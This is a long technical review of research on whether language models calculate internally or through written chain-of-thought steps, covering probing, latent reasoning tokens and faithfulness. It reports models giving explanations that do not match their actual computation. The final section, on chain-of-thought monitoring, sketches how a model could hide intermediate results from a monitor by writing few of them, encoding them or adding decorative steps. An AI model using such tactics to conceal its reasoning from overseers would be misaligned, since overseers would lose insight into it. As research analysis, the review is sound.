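In algebra with letters, the answer is an expression rather than a number. For example, (x + 3)(2x − 5) expands to the equivalent expression 2x² + x − 15. The model has to calculate each coefficient, and the coefficient of x comes from 6 − 5, which doesn't appear in the answer. Even a direct answer takes at least one forward pass for each token, but those passes help less than written steps would, because having written 2x² doesn't help the model find the next coefficient.

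In longer problems, an intermediate value can be an expression. One question from Saxton and colleagues applies three functions to x in turn. The first doubles x and adds 3, the second multiplies the result by −5 and subtracts 8, and the third multiplies by 7 and subtracts 4. The first two steps give −10x − 23, and the answer is −70x − 165. A model that answers directly must either hold something equivalent to −10x − 23 in its internal states or find each coefficient separately, for example by computing −70 as 7 × (−5) × 2.

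Another of their question types asks the model to rearrange (x + 1)(2x + 3) as ax² + bx + c and give only b, which is 5. This would suit tests of hidden calculation in current models, because with a single number as the answer, the model can't spread the work over several written terms.

The transformer did much better than the recurrent networks at expanding, collecting terms, composing functions and finding named coefficients. Saxton and colleagues suspected that this is because it can keep several coefficients available at once. However, when they gave it real exam questions, it factorised y² − 10y + 16 as (y − 2)(y + 4). The form and the first factor are correct, but the product expands to give a constant term of −8 instead of 16.

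### Transformers trained only on algebra

Writing out partial products can make a large difference even to a model trained only to multiply polynomials. Kera, Arakawa and Sato (2025), in *CALT*, trained transformers to multiply polynomials in x and y, each with at most three terms and a degree of at most 2. In one version, they reduced every coefficient modulo 7, so that (x + 3)(x + 5) becomes x² + x + 1 instead of x² + 8x + 15. They trained each model on 100,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 problems.

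With coefficients modulo 7, the model got 31.7 percent of the products right when it had to write the final product directly. Accuracy rose to 74.2 percent when it first wrote the product of the first two polynomials, then of the first three, and so on. With ordinary whole-number coefficients, it scored 81.2 percent without writing any partial products.

Memorised answers can't explain even the lowest of these scores, because the training examples cover almost none of the roughly 20 billion ways to choose three such polynomials modulo 7. The model must have learned something general about multiplying polynomials, but nobody has looked inside it to find out what.

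The gain from partial products has two possible causes, which the scores don't separate. The model can read a partial product it has already written, so each new product involves only two polynomials. It also receives more instruction during training, because the examples include the simpler products as well as the final one. The difference between 31.7 and 81.2 percent is also hard to interpret, because the whole-number problems used only coefficients from −2 to 2.

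A direct answer in this experiment still takes many forward passes. One of the products has 13 terms and takes about 50 tokens to write. Kera and colleagues call this ordinary token-by-token writing "chain of thought". The terms of the final product differ from partial products, though, because the model doesn't normally need one term to calculate another.

The best-known earlier example of such a specialist is a transformer that Lample and Charton trained in 2019 to write the symbolic integral of a function without any working. A right answer shows that the model found an expression whose derivative is the given function, but not that it followed a textbook method such as integration by parts. According to *ASyMOB* (2025), a newer benchmark for symbolic mathematics, most of Lample and Charton's 5,000 test problems are basic.

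These specialized models show that a transformer can learn to transform expressions without written steps if it sees enough examples of one task, but not that a general model has learned to do so from ordinary text, where most worked examples include the steps. Their vocabulary is also designed for the task. In Kera and colleagues' example, a coefficient or an exponent is always one token, whereas a general model may have to piece numbers together from digits.

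### Does a general model learn the rule or the notation?

A model that has learned the rule for expanding brackets should apply it whatever the variables are called. Gorceix, Le Chenadec and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Mathematical Rules with Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B on problems with arbitrary words as variables, such as (−5 + soccer − dog) × (blue − sky). The more varied the names were in training, the better the model expanded brackets with names it had not seen. This suggests that when a model is trained on few names, the rule it learns depends partly on those names.

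Small changes in notation mattered too. After training on equations written as A/B, a Llama 3 8B model failed on test problems that used A × 1/B, which someone who understood division would recognize as equivalent.

Gorceix and colleagues also found that letters were about as hard as numbers in problems about the price of fruit. Cheng and colleagues had found letters much easier, but their models only had to write down an expression such as x × (y/60). The fruit problems also required the model to simplify and solve an equation. Letters therefore seem to be easier because they leave the model nothing to calculate, and this advantage seems to disappear when the model has to manipulate the expression it has written.

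A general-purpose model can fail at algebra with strict rules even when it writes out the steps. *Equality Saturation Guided by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o failed almost every time it had to factorise polynomials by writing out a chain of permitted rewrites. It often skipped steps or used rules that weren't available. These failures don't show whether it worked out the skipped steps internally.

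When letters stand for particular numbers, as in a = b + 1 with b defined elsewhere, the question is again whether the model works out the value of b. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) compares pairs of problems that differ as little as possible, to distinguish a value the model has computed from numbers it has only copied or mixed together.

The evidence therefore suggests that models expand and simplify expressions by applying learned rules rather than recalling whole answers. In general-purpose models, these rules seem to depend partly on notation. There is no good evidence yet that these models form a hidden intermediate expression such as −10x − 23.

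### When every letter changes its meaning

A model can't rely on stored facts about a symbol if the symbol means something different in each problem. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a four-layer transformer on problems of this kind. Each sequence listed up to 200 facts such as "bd = k", and the model had to complete the last one. The letters stood for elements of a group, which is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set and follows certain rules. For example, the operation might be addition modulo 3. If k is 0, b is 1 and d is 2, then bd = k, because 1 + 2 leaves no remainder when divided by 3. In the next sequence, k might stand for 2 or for an element of a different group.

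The model became almost perfect on facts that it could not copy from earlier in the sequence. It also worked on groups of eight elements that were not in its training data. It failed on tables that follow none of the rules for groups, so it had learned to use those rules rather than a general method for completing tables.

Todd and colleagues identified three mechanisms beyond copying a fact that has already appeared:

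- **Copying with the letters reversed.** If the sequence contains "bd = k", the model answers "db =" with k. One attention head does most of this work. It copies the answer even in groups where the order matters and the result is wrong.
- **Recognising the identity.** The identity is the element that changes nothing, like 0 in addition. If "kb = b" has appeared, k must be the identity, and "kd =" must be d. One attention head raises the scores of both k and d, and another lowers the score of k.
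- **Elimination.** In a group, combining b with different elements always gives different results. If the elements are k, b and d, and the sequence contains "bk = b" and "bd = k", then "bb =" can only be d. The model keeps track of which letters belong together and which of them it can rule out.

Interventions supported all three mechanisms. For example, Todd and colleagues found a part of the model's state that represents which letters belong together. When they copied it from one sequence to another, the model gave the answer predicted by the new combination 99.8 percent of the time. In sequences designed to require one mechanism, the model's accuracy was between 97 and 100 percent.

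The three mechanisms find the answer by copying or by ruling out alternatives, and the model never needs to work out that b stands for 1. None of them evaluates anything the way a model might to get from 21 to 42. They are also unlike the circles that models use to add ordinary numbers. A circle is useful only if each symbol has a fixed place on it, and here the places change with every sequence.

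The model's weakest method was the only one that requires an intermediate result. Suppose the question is "xy =" and the sequence contains "gd = y", "xg = f" and "fd = z". Since y is g combined with d, the model can combine x with g to get f, then combine f with d to get z. The model solved only 60 percent of such problems, and it learned to do so last in training. Todd and colleagues did not trace how it solves the ones it gets right, so there is no evidence that it forms f.

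## Can training replace written steps with internal ones?

Training can replace written steps with internal ones on narrow tasks, such as multiplying two numbers of a fixed length. The usual approach is to train a model to do the task with the steps written out, then remove the steps during further training.

Deng, Prasad and colleagues tested an early version in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023). They trained a teacher model to write out the steps of a problem, and a second network to predict some of the teacher's internal states from the question alone. A student model then used these predictions to answer without writing out the steps. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers rose from 2 to 96 percent. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers instead of 24, reached only 10 percent, perhaps because it had too few layers for the steps.

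On word problems, the researchers could at first translate the predicted states back into words that resembled the teacher's steps. Training the two networks together on the answers alone then raised accuracy from 9.4 to 21.9 percent, but the translated words no longer made sense.

### Removing the steps a few at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, did without the teacher and removed the written steps gradually. For 12 × 34, the steps are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. The model reads and writes every number backwards, units first, because carries also start from the units. This is what it has to write after "2 1 × 4 3 =" at some of the stages:

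| Stage | Remaining steps and answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 6 | = 8 0 4 |

At stage 4, for example, the model must still add 48 to 360, but it no longer writes the 48.

The researchers removed eight tokens after each pass through the training data. Removing sixteen at a time made the training fail. Even at the slower pace, accuracy sometimes dropped to zero before recovering. Two runs were identical except for their random seed, but only one learned to multiply nine-digit numbers.

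Removing the steps from the end instead of the beginning also worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can spread the early steps over all the question's positions, but has only a few positions left before the answer for the last steps, which depend on earlier ones.

When the written steps were gradually removed during training, GPT-2 Small got 99 percent of products of two nine-digit numbers right. After ordinary training on questions and answers, the same model scored 29 percent on four-digit numbers and 1 percent on five-digit ones. The written working for nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens, but the model's 12 layers didn't necessarily replace 246 sequential steps, because the model can compute the 81 single-digit products in parallel and still has a forward pass for each digit of the answer. With eleven-digit numbers, it still needed some of the written steps.

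The gains were smaller on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. Mistral 7B scored 38 percent after training on answers alone, 51 percent after gradual removal of the steps and 68 percent with written steps. For Microsoft's Phi-3 3.8B, the scores were 28, 31 and 74 percent. Two years later, Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) reported in *LoRi* that methods of this kind still often do worse than written steps.

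### Why ordinary training fails at long multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* They trained two transformers, each with two layers, on the same 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. The model trained only on questions and answers got less than 1 percent of new products right, while the model trained with written steps that were gradually removed got 100 percent.

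The failing model still got about 81 percent of individual digits right. It quickly learned the first digit and the last two, and later the third from the right, but never the four in between. A 12-layer model failed the same way.

A middle digit of a product depends on many pairs of digits. To combine them, the model needs a running sum, which is the total of a column plus the carry from the column to its right. In 8331 × 5015, the hundreds column contains 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, which add up to 18. The carry from the tens column is 1, so the running sum is 19, and the model should write 9 and carry 1.

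Bai and colleagues trained linear probes to read the running sums for the third to seventh digits from the right. The probes were much more accurate on the successful model than on the failing one. Because linear probes can add, this result may show only that the right products had reached the right position. But the researchers also changed single digits in the question, and some changes that should have affected the answer's middle digits didn't alter the failing model's scores for them.

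The successful model combines distant digits by storing pairs of them at earlier positions. In its first layer, each attention head selects one digit from each number and stores the pair at the current position. In 8331 × 5015, the model stores the pair for 3 × 5 when it reads the units digit of 5015, and the pairs for 3 × 1 and 1 × 0 two positions later. When it is about to write the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer retrieve these pairs and the ones that determine the carry.

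An attention head stores a weighted sum of two vectors, one for each digit. This sum identifies the pair, but the multiplication probably happens in the feed-forward blocks. The digit vectors lie on circles, as they do in larger models.

The internal calculation doesn't seem to follow the written steps it replaced. Those steps multiplied 8331 by one digit of 5015 at a time, whereas the model fetches pairs of digits column by column. However, the probes tested only for column totals, so the model may also compute the products that appeared in the written steps.

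Bai and colleagues taught the two-layer model the task without any written steps by also training it to predict the running sum at each digit. It reached 99 percent accuracy, so the model was large enough to do the calculation, even though training on answers alone hadn't taught it to.

More data and larger models can help a language model calculate without written steps. In 2023, Deng and colleagues got 76 percent on four-digit products from GPT-2 Medium after ordinary training on ten times as many examples, though GPT-2 Large reached only 34 percent. MathGLM-2B, which has two billion parameters, reached 95 percent without written steps. These results don't support the UChicago Data Science Institute's general claim that the failing model is trapped however long it trains or however large it gets.

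### Latent reasoning tokens

Gradually removing written steps during training adds no layers to a forward pass. Latent reasoning tokens get around this limit by feeding the model's final vector back in as the next input, in place of a word. The result goes through the layers again, so latent tokens add depth, unlike filler tokens. After a fixed number of these passes, often six, the model returns to ordinary text and answers.

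In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) examined two such models, Coconut and CODI. Coconut learns by a version of gradual removal that replaces the written steps with latent tokens. CODI learns two ways of answering at the same time, one with written steps and one with latent tokens, and its training pushes the internal state just before the answer to be similar in both cases. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a training target for each latent step.

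Among models built on GPT-2 Small, those that used latent tokens scored much higher on word problems than one that answered directly. The direct model got 16.8 percent right, Coconut 33.1 percent and CODI 42.2 percent, compared with 41.6 percent for a model that wrote out its steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, however, Coconut and CODI often gave the same answers after Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed all the latent tokens. Either those puzzles were too easy to need the extra computation, or the gains on them came from the training.

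Dilgren and Wiegreffe also translated the latent tokens into vocabulary and searched for the expected steps. For a problem that asks for the total time spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus, the expected values are 30, 40 and 70. They found a complete set of steps for 71 to 93 percent of correct answers and only 24 to 36 percent of wrong ones. The difference suggests that the steps help the model get the answer right. But the wrong answers may also come from longer problems, where a complete match is less likely.

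### A polynomial applied step by step

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) tested whether a model uses the values in its latent tokens. They trained a three-layer CODI model with six latent tokens to repeatedly multiply the current value by the next number, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 7, the first step gives 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The second gives 13 × 7 + 1 = 92, which leaves a remainder of 42. If all three inputs are the same number x, these steps evaluate x³ + x + 1 modulo 50 by Horner's rule.

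On two-step problems, Liang and Pan could read the intermediate value (13 in the example) at all six latent tokens. When they replaced the model's state at the first latent token with the state from a problem that had the same last input but a different intermediate value, the model gave the other problem's answer 80 percent of the time. The same replacement at the fifth token had this effect only 0.5 percent of the time. The model therefore uses the intermediate value from the early latent tokens.

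The model instead copies the last input (7 in the example) straight to the answer position and combines it there with the intermediate value. When Liang and Pan corrupted this input, restoring the correct states at the latent tokens never repaired the answer, but restoring the state at the answer position always did.

The same swap worked even more often, 90 percent of the time, at the marker just before the first latent token. So an ordinary forward pass had already computed the intermediate value, and the latent tokens mostly kept it available. On three-step problems, two intermediate values appeared in order in most training runs, with the second appearing near the end of the latent tokens.

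When a problem had four or more steps, Liang and Pan could usually read only the last one or two intermediate values. On problems with 31 steps, giving the model up to 20 latent tokens or up to seven layers didn't produce a longer chain.

### Prime and composite moduli

When the modulus was a prime number, even the last intermediate value disappeared from the latent tokens on longer problems. These are the percentages of correct answers on problems with up to 32 inputs:

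| Modulus | Direct answer | Latent tokens | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 5.4 | 8.7 | 100 |
| 43 (prime) | 5.3 | 8.6 | 28.7 |
| 47 (prime) | 2.1 | 8.3 | 90.9 |
| 46 = 2 × 23 | 5.9 | 16.7 | 93.6 |
| 49 = 7 × 7 | 8.5 | 20.0 | 100 |
| 50 = 2 × 5 × 5 | 25.8 | 44.0 | 100 |
| 48 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 | 45.6 | 91.1 | 100 |

Liang and Pan's explanation is that composite moduli let the model discard information about earlier inputs. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns both 13 and 18 into 31, so later steps don't depend on which one it was. About 59 percent of the possible multipliers merge values like this because they share a factor with 50. The last few inputs therefore largely determine the answer. Modulo 41, no multiplier merges any values, so every input affects the answer.

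The scores for 46 and 49 suggest that the amount of lost information matters more than whether the modulus is prime. Both numbers are composite, but the model did badly on them. Modulo 49, only 6 of the 48 multipliers merge any values. Modulo 46, about half do, but nearly all of those merge values only in pairs.

Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a task without arithmetic, where each step applied a function from a fixed list to one of 50 states. On problems with seven or nine steps, the last intermediate state was readable if some functions merged states, but not if all were reversible.

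The 91.1 percent accuracy for modulus 48 is weak evidence of a long hidden calculation, because a model can get many of these answers right by following only the last few steps. The two- and three-step problems provide better evidence because their intermediate values are readable and necessary for the answer.

### Learning a rule without seeing its steps

Removing intermediate values from the training examples can also make it harder for a model to apply what it has learned to new combinations. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers to identify two operations from their results. The seven possible operations act on the binary digits of numbers from 0 to 63. Given 5, 3, 8 and 14, for example, the model could answer XOR and OR, because 5 XOR 3 is 6 and 6 OR 8 is 14. A fifth input let the model apply the second operation once more.

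Gray left one of the 49 ordered pairs of operations out of the training data each time. Some models learned to write both the names of the operations and the intermediate values, while others learned to write only the names. The table shows their average accuracy on the missing pair, in percent, and the best score from three simpler prediction methods.

| Missing pair | With intermediate values | Names only | Simpler methods |
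|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 73.2 | 29.1 | 13.8 |
| AND, then left shift | 55.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Right shift, then XOR | 28.2 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| NAND, then OR | 54.4 | 33.3 | 3.2 |

Gray writes that leaving out the intermediate values roughly halves accuracy, though the average drop is somewhat larger, from 53 to 21 percent. Models that wrote only the names still beat the simpler methods on three of the four pairs, so they had learned something about the operations that carried over to new combinations.

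This experiment doesn't show why the intermediate values help. They give the model more to learn from during training, but they also let it write down partial results during the test. The long-multiplication study separates these two effects better, because its extra training target helped even though the model wrote no steps at test time.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, offer a theory of why skipping steps is hard to learn. In their example, every input is 1 or −1, and the model must learn to multiply certain inputs without being told which ones. If the answer is the product of four inputs, knowing any three of them doesn't help predict it. Written steps break the problem into products of two inputs, which are much easier to discover.

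For a simplified one-layer transformer, Li and colleagues prove that the training signal for a combination of r inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/mʳ, where m is the number of tokens in the context. The number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to m²⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾. With 30 tokens, and ignoring constant factors, a combination of two inputs needs at least 900 examples, and a combination of four needs at least 729 million.

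Most arithmetic is easier than this because parts of the input usually give some information about the answer, as with the first and last digits of a product. The middle digits are closer to the hard case, which may be why the model that failed in the multiplication study never learned them. Removing the written steps gradually probably helps because the model never has to learn many missing steps at once.

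Li and colleagues tried another remedy, training each latent token to match the step it replaced. On their own set of logic problems, the model was about as accurate as one that wrote out its steps, and 54 times as fast.

### Do general models learn hidden steps without special training?

These experiments show that training can produce a transformer that carries out a multi-step calculation internally. They do not show that a general-purpose model does so unprompted. The successful models learned one kind of task, usually from thousands of examples with written steps or with targets for the intermediate values. Ordinary text also contains worked examples, but training on it does not remove their steps on a schedule.

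Hidden steps can form without this help. One of Liang and Pan's three-layer models, trained only on questions and answers, formed every intermediate value of a five-step problem at successive input positions. A similar five-layer model showed almost no trace of these values. Whether ordinary training produces hidden steps may therefore depend on details that have little to do with the task.

The failures of small models don't reliably carry over to large ones either. Kimi K2.5, for example, scored high on four-digit products. Researchers have to test a general model directly to find out whether it calculates in steps, as they did when they changed the 21 and the 42 inside Claude Opus 4.5.

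## Does a written chain of thought report the calculation the model performed?

A model's answer often depends on numbers in its written steps, but the steps are a much less reliable guide to how the model found each number. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how well written reasoning reports the computation behind an answer. The term covers three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

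Suppose a model writes "4 + 17 = 21, 21 × 2 = 42, 42 + 7 = 49". It may have computed the 49 internally before it wrote the 21. The answer also may not depend on the written steps. To test this, one can change the written 21 to 22 and let the model continue. A model that uses its steps should then write 44 and 51. Finally, the steps may not describe the model's method, because a model that adds 4 and 17 by representing them on a set of circles still writes "4 + 17 = 21".

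A model could use its written steps even when they don't fully report its calculation. It could compute 49 early and still take its final answer from the written steps. It could also find 21 by a method the text doesn't mention, then use the written 21 in the next line.

### Looking for the answer before the first step

In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) looked for early answers in chains of small sums. In one of their problems, A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C and C = 1 + 2, and the model has to find A. Three solved examples in the prompt show it which steps to write, so it copies out the equations and works through C = 3, B = 5 and A = 6. Every value is a single digit.

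The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every layer and token position. If a probe can read A while the model is still processing the question, the answer may have existed before the steps. The first version of the study reported that Qwen2.5-7B solved single sums before it wrote anything and left longer calculations for the written steps. The final version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), reports much lower scores. These are the best probe accuracies, in percent, before the first written step:

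| Value | Operations needed | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 3 | 1 | 99.8 | 50.6 |
| B = 5 | 2 | 49.0 | 22.6 |
| A = 6 | 3 | 25.1 | 18.1 |

The drop is probably due to a stricter test of the probes. Only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a single-digit result, and in the first version the same expressions could appear in both training and test problems. A probe could therefore learn that a state containing "1 + 2" goes with the label 3, even if the model had not added anything. In the final version, no expression in the test problems appeared in the training problems.

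The stricter test also reversed a conclusion about irrelevant equations. The first version found that models compute every variable in the problem, even those they don't need, because a probe could read an unneeded sum 99 percent of the time. With the stricter test, the probe's accuracy was 44 percent, and Kudo and colleagues now suggest that models skip such sums.

The 50.6 percent score for C is still well above chance. The model may have done part of the addition early, or the probe may have done part of it from the two digits. The score for the final answer needs little explanation. On a two-step problem, five of the nine models tested had exactly the same score, 17.8 percent, which is probably what a probe gets by always choosing the most common digit.

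Once the model was writing, the probes could decode each value almost perfectly, usually from a few tokens before it appeared in the text. So there is no good evidence that the model computed the answer to these problems before writing the steps.

### Answers that come long before the text reveals them

For some other questions, the answer does seem to come first. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large models that reason at length before replying, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and compared three ways of finding the answer partway through the reasoning:

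- They trained probes to predict the model's final choice from its internal states so far.
- They cut the reasoning short and made the model choose at once.
- They gave the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether it showed a final choice yet.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, the first two methods identified the choice accurately from the beginning, while Gemini could not do so until much later. In 215 of 522 replies by DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90 percent confident at the first step and stayed so to the end. One of these replies answered a question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence never changed.

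Boppana and colleagues call this kind of reasoning performative. Much of it was also unnecessary for the result. When they stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97 percent of the accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68 percent fewer tokens.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how much the rise in the probe's accuracy differed from the rise in Gemini's as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker in that model.

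However, a probe that predicts the final answer may be detecting the model's preparation to write an option's name rather than a decision. Before a model writes a name, its internal state must contain the information needed to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), using puzzles with several candidate answers. They probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to mention 97 percent of the time. A second probe of the same design, trained to find the final answer, was right 22 percent of the time, against 19 percent by chance.

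The final answer in these puzzles became readable only as the model was about to write it. The probe was right 18 percent of the time sixteen tokens before the model stated the answer in its conclusion, 39 percent at four tokens before, and 86 percent at one token before.

This is a good reason to distrust a probe result on its own, but it probably doesn't overturn the finding on MMLU. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with its reasoning switched on, using a probe that had access to all the text so far. The final answer was much easier to read with the probe than the next option the model would mention. Boppana and colleagues got similar results without a probe, by forcing the model to choose an answer before it finished reasoning. However, forcing a choice shows only that the model could answer at that point, not that it had already done so.

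### Recall, calculation and difficulty

Task difficulty explains much of the disagreement between the two studies, if difficulty means how much the model must calculate rather than how hard a person would find the question. Most people would find 2 + 3 easier than a history exam question, but a model can recall the history answer in one forward pass, while it has to work out the value of A in a chain of random sums. Boppana and colleagues make a similar distinction between MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, and GPQA questions, which need several steps of reasoning. Kudo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cox that found the same split. Probes could read a model's answers to sports questions before it began to reason, but did poorly on logical deduction.

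How difficult a question is also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, a probe could read the answer near the start of the reasoning in the full DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters). In a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half.

This can't be the whole explanation, though, because two or three single-digit sums are not very hard for a language model. GPT-4o nearly always solved three-step chains without writing out the steps if they didn't subtract a variable. The models that Kudo and colleagues tested are smaller, but some could probably also solve many of the study's problems directly. If so, a model that is going to write out the steps may delay a calculation it could do internally.

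The probes Kudo and colleagues used also differed, in that they read one token position at a time. Boppana and colleagues report that such probes did no better than chance on their questions, and that they needed probes that combine the states at many positions. Kudo and colleagues could therefore have missed an early answer spread over several tokens. Their patching experiments are better evidence because they test what the model uses, not just what a probe can read.

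### Changing the steps to see whether the answer changes

In the arithmetic chains, the final answer depended on the written steps and hardly at all on what the model had worked out before writing them. One experiment in the first version of the study used the problem A = 1 + B with B = 2 + 4, so the answer was 7. Kudo and colleagues replaced the model's internal states at the end of the second equation with states from a problem where B = 2 + 3. When the model then wrote its own steps, it answered 6 in all 2,000 test cases. When they made it keep the original steps, with the 4, it answered 7 every time.

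In the first result, the replaced states were at the digit that differed, so the model may just have copied a 3 instead of a 4 into its steps. The result therefore doesn't show that an early sum influenced the answer. The second result is more informative because the written steps completely overrode whatever the altered states contained.

For the final version, they patched four layers of one equation at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed an answer only if the patched equation contained the answer or was the most recent one to supply a value the answer needed. For example, patching "B = 2 + 3" in the written steps changed the "B = 5" that followed. Patching the same equation in the original question had almost no effect in Qwen2.5-7B and a weak effect in models from other families.

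The format may partly explain this strong preference for recent text. The examples taught the model to copy out each equation before solving it, so everything it needed was always close by. A model that writes shorter steps would have to refer back to the question more often.

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to multiply numbers by writing out the steps, in lines such as "9*7=63" with a digit to write and a digit to carry. They then changed one number in the steps, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. If the written numbers work like variables in a computer program, every later line should use the new value.

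In one case the model was calculating 8493 × 7, which is 59,451. The first product is 3 × 7 = 21, so the model wrote 1 and carried 2. Zhu and colleagues changed the carry to 4. The next column then became 63 + 4 = 67 instead of 65, and the model wrote 59,471. This is the result that follows from the altered carry, which is good evidence that the model used the written number.

Many changes did not propagate through the later steps, most often because the model used a shortcut. In the line for 7967 × 1000, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as it should, but the model still gave the line's result as 7,967,000. It had apparently learned that multiplying by 1 means copying the number, so it ignored the digits it had just written. Part of the working for that line therefore had no effect on the line's result, although that result did go into the final sum.

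When Zhu and colleagues trained the model on written steps that used only numbers and symbols, without words such as "digit" and "carry", its accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The model also multiplied about as well when single vectors replaced the written digit and carry of each small product. It needed somewhere to store the intermediate values, but it didn't need to write an explanation that a person could follow.

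The researchers had trained this model on the same kind of working they tested, so it may rely on the steps more than a general model would. Zhao, Sun and colleagues found that models that write long reasoning of their own use some steps but not others, which they call decorative. They changed numbers in the steps just before the model stopped to check its work, at a point marked by a phrase such as "wait", and asked for the answer again. In one example, the written check was correct but the model did not use it and gave a wrong answer, while in another it followed the check and answered correctly.

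Expressions of doubt sometimes reflect uncertainty in the model. In DeepSeek-R1's replies to MMLU questions, Boppana and colleagues found reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking about twice as often per step in replies where the probe was not fully confident throughout. On one question about Python, the probe initially favoured the answer for Python 2, and its prediction changed at about the same point as the model wrote about the difference in Python 3. But across models and question sets, they found that neither such remarks nor shifts in the probe's prediction consistently came first.

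Sometimes an early decision shapes the written reasoning, rather than the reverse. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model would decide to use an external tool. A probe could often predict the choice before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the model's internal state towards the opposite choice, the decision changed in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. The study tested choices between actions, not calculations, but it gives a reason not to treat a coherent argument as evidence of how a model decided.

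### How Claude adds 36 and 59, and how it explains the sum

A model can write out a correct calculation that differs from the one it performed. The best-known example is Claude 3.5 Haiku's sum of 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues found that one path in the model estimated the sum at roughly 92, while another computed its last digit, 5. The estimate doesn't have to be accurate, since any value from 91 to 99, combined with that last digit, would give 95.

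When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 in the tens place. This arithmetic is correct, but the traced paths contain no carried 1. The size estimate already includes the extra ten.

The two methods would give different answers if someone replaced the result for the last digits, 6 + 9, with the result for 6 + 0. With the school method, there would be nothing to carry, so the answer would be 86. With the two paths, the answer would be 96, the number ending in 6 that is closest to 92.

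Ordinary training can produce this mismatch. Claude learned to explain addition from text in which people describe the school method, but it learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions, whatever internal method produced them. Nothing in that training makes the explanation match the method, and the model may have no access to the internal paths it used to add when it writes the explanation.

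This example is weaker evidence about chains of thought than people often assume, because the model explained its method only after answering. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" first, the later digits might well have depended on the carry, as they did in the model that Zhu and colleagues trained. The school method would then have been a fair description of the whole calculation, though not of how the model found the 15.

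Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes another mathematical example, in which Claude settles on the number a calculation should end with and then finds steps that lead to it. If the result has to be 4 and the last step multiplies by 5, a model can write 0.8 as the value before that step without having calculated it. Checking only the last step would not reveal this, because 0.8 times 5 is 4.

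Researchers can sometimes establish how a model calculates without relying on its own explanation. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* that they fully verified how a transformer adds whole numbers, including rare cases. They trained that model specifically for addition, and nobody has done anything comparable for a large general model.

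### When the model can't do without the steps

Written steps are most informative when a task is too long for the model to do internally. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argue this in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), and Korbak, Balesni and colleagues make a similar argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). Both papers are mainly about monitoring, where a person or a second model reads the reasoning to catch harmful behaviour, but the argument applies equally to arithmetic.

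If a calculation needs more sequential steps than a model can perform in one forward pass, the model has to write down intermediate results and use at least some of them to finish the calculation.

The argument shows only that a model must write down some of its intermediate results. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps that must be done in sequence, and a model can do five of them in one pass. Before the answer, it needs to write only the results of steps 5, 10 and 15, which are three of the 19 intermediate values. It could also write them in a form that a reader wouldn't recognize, or surround them with steps it doesn't use. The argument doesn't apply to models that feed vectors back to themselves instead of words.

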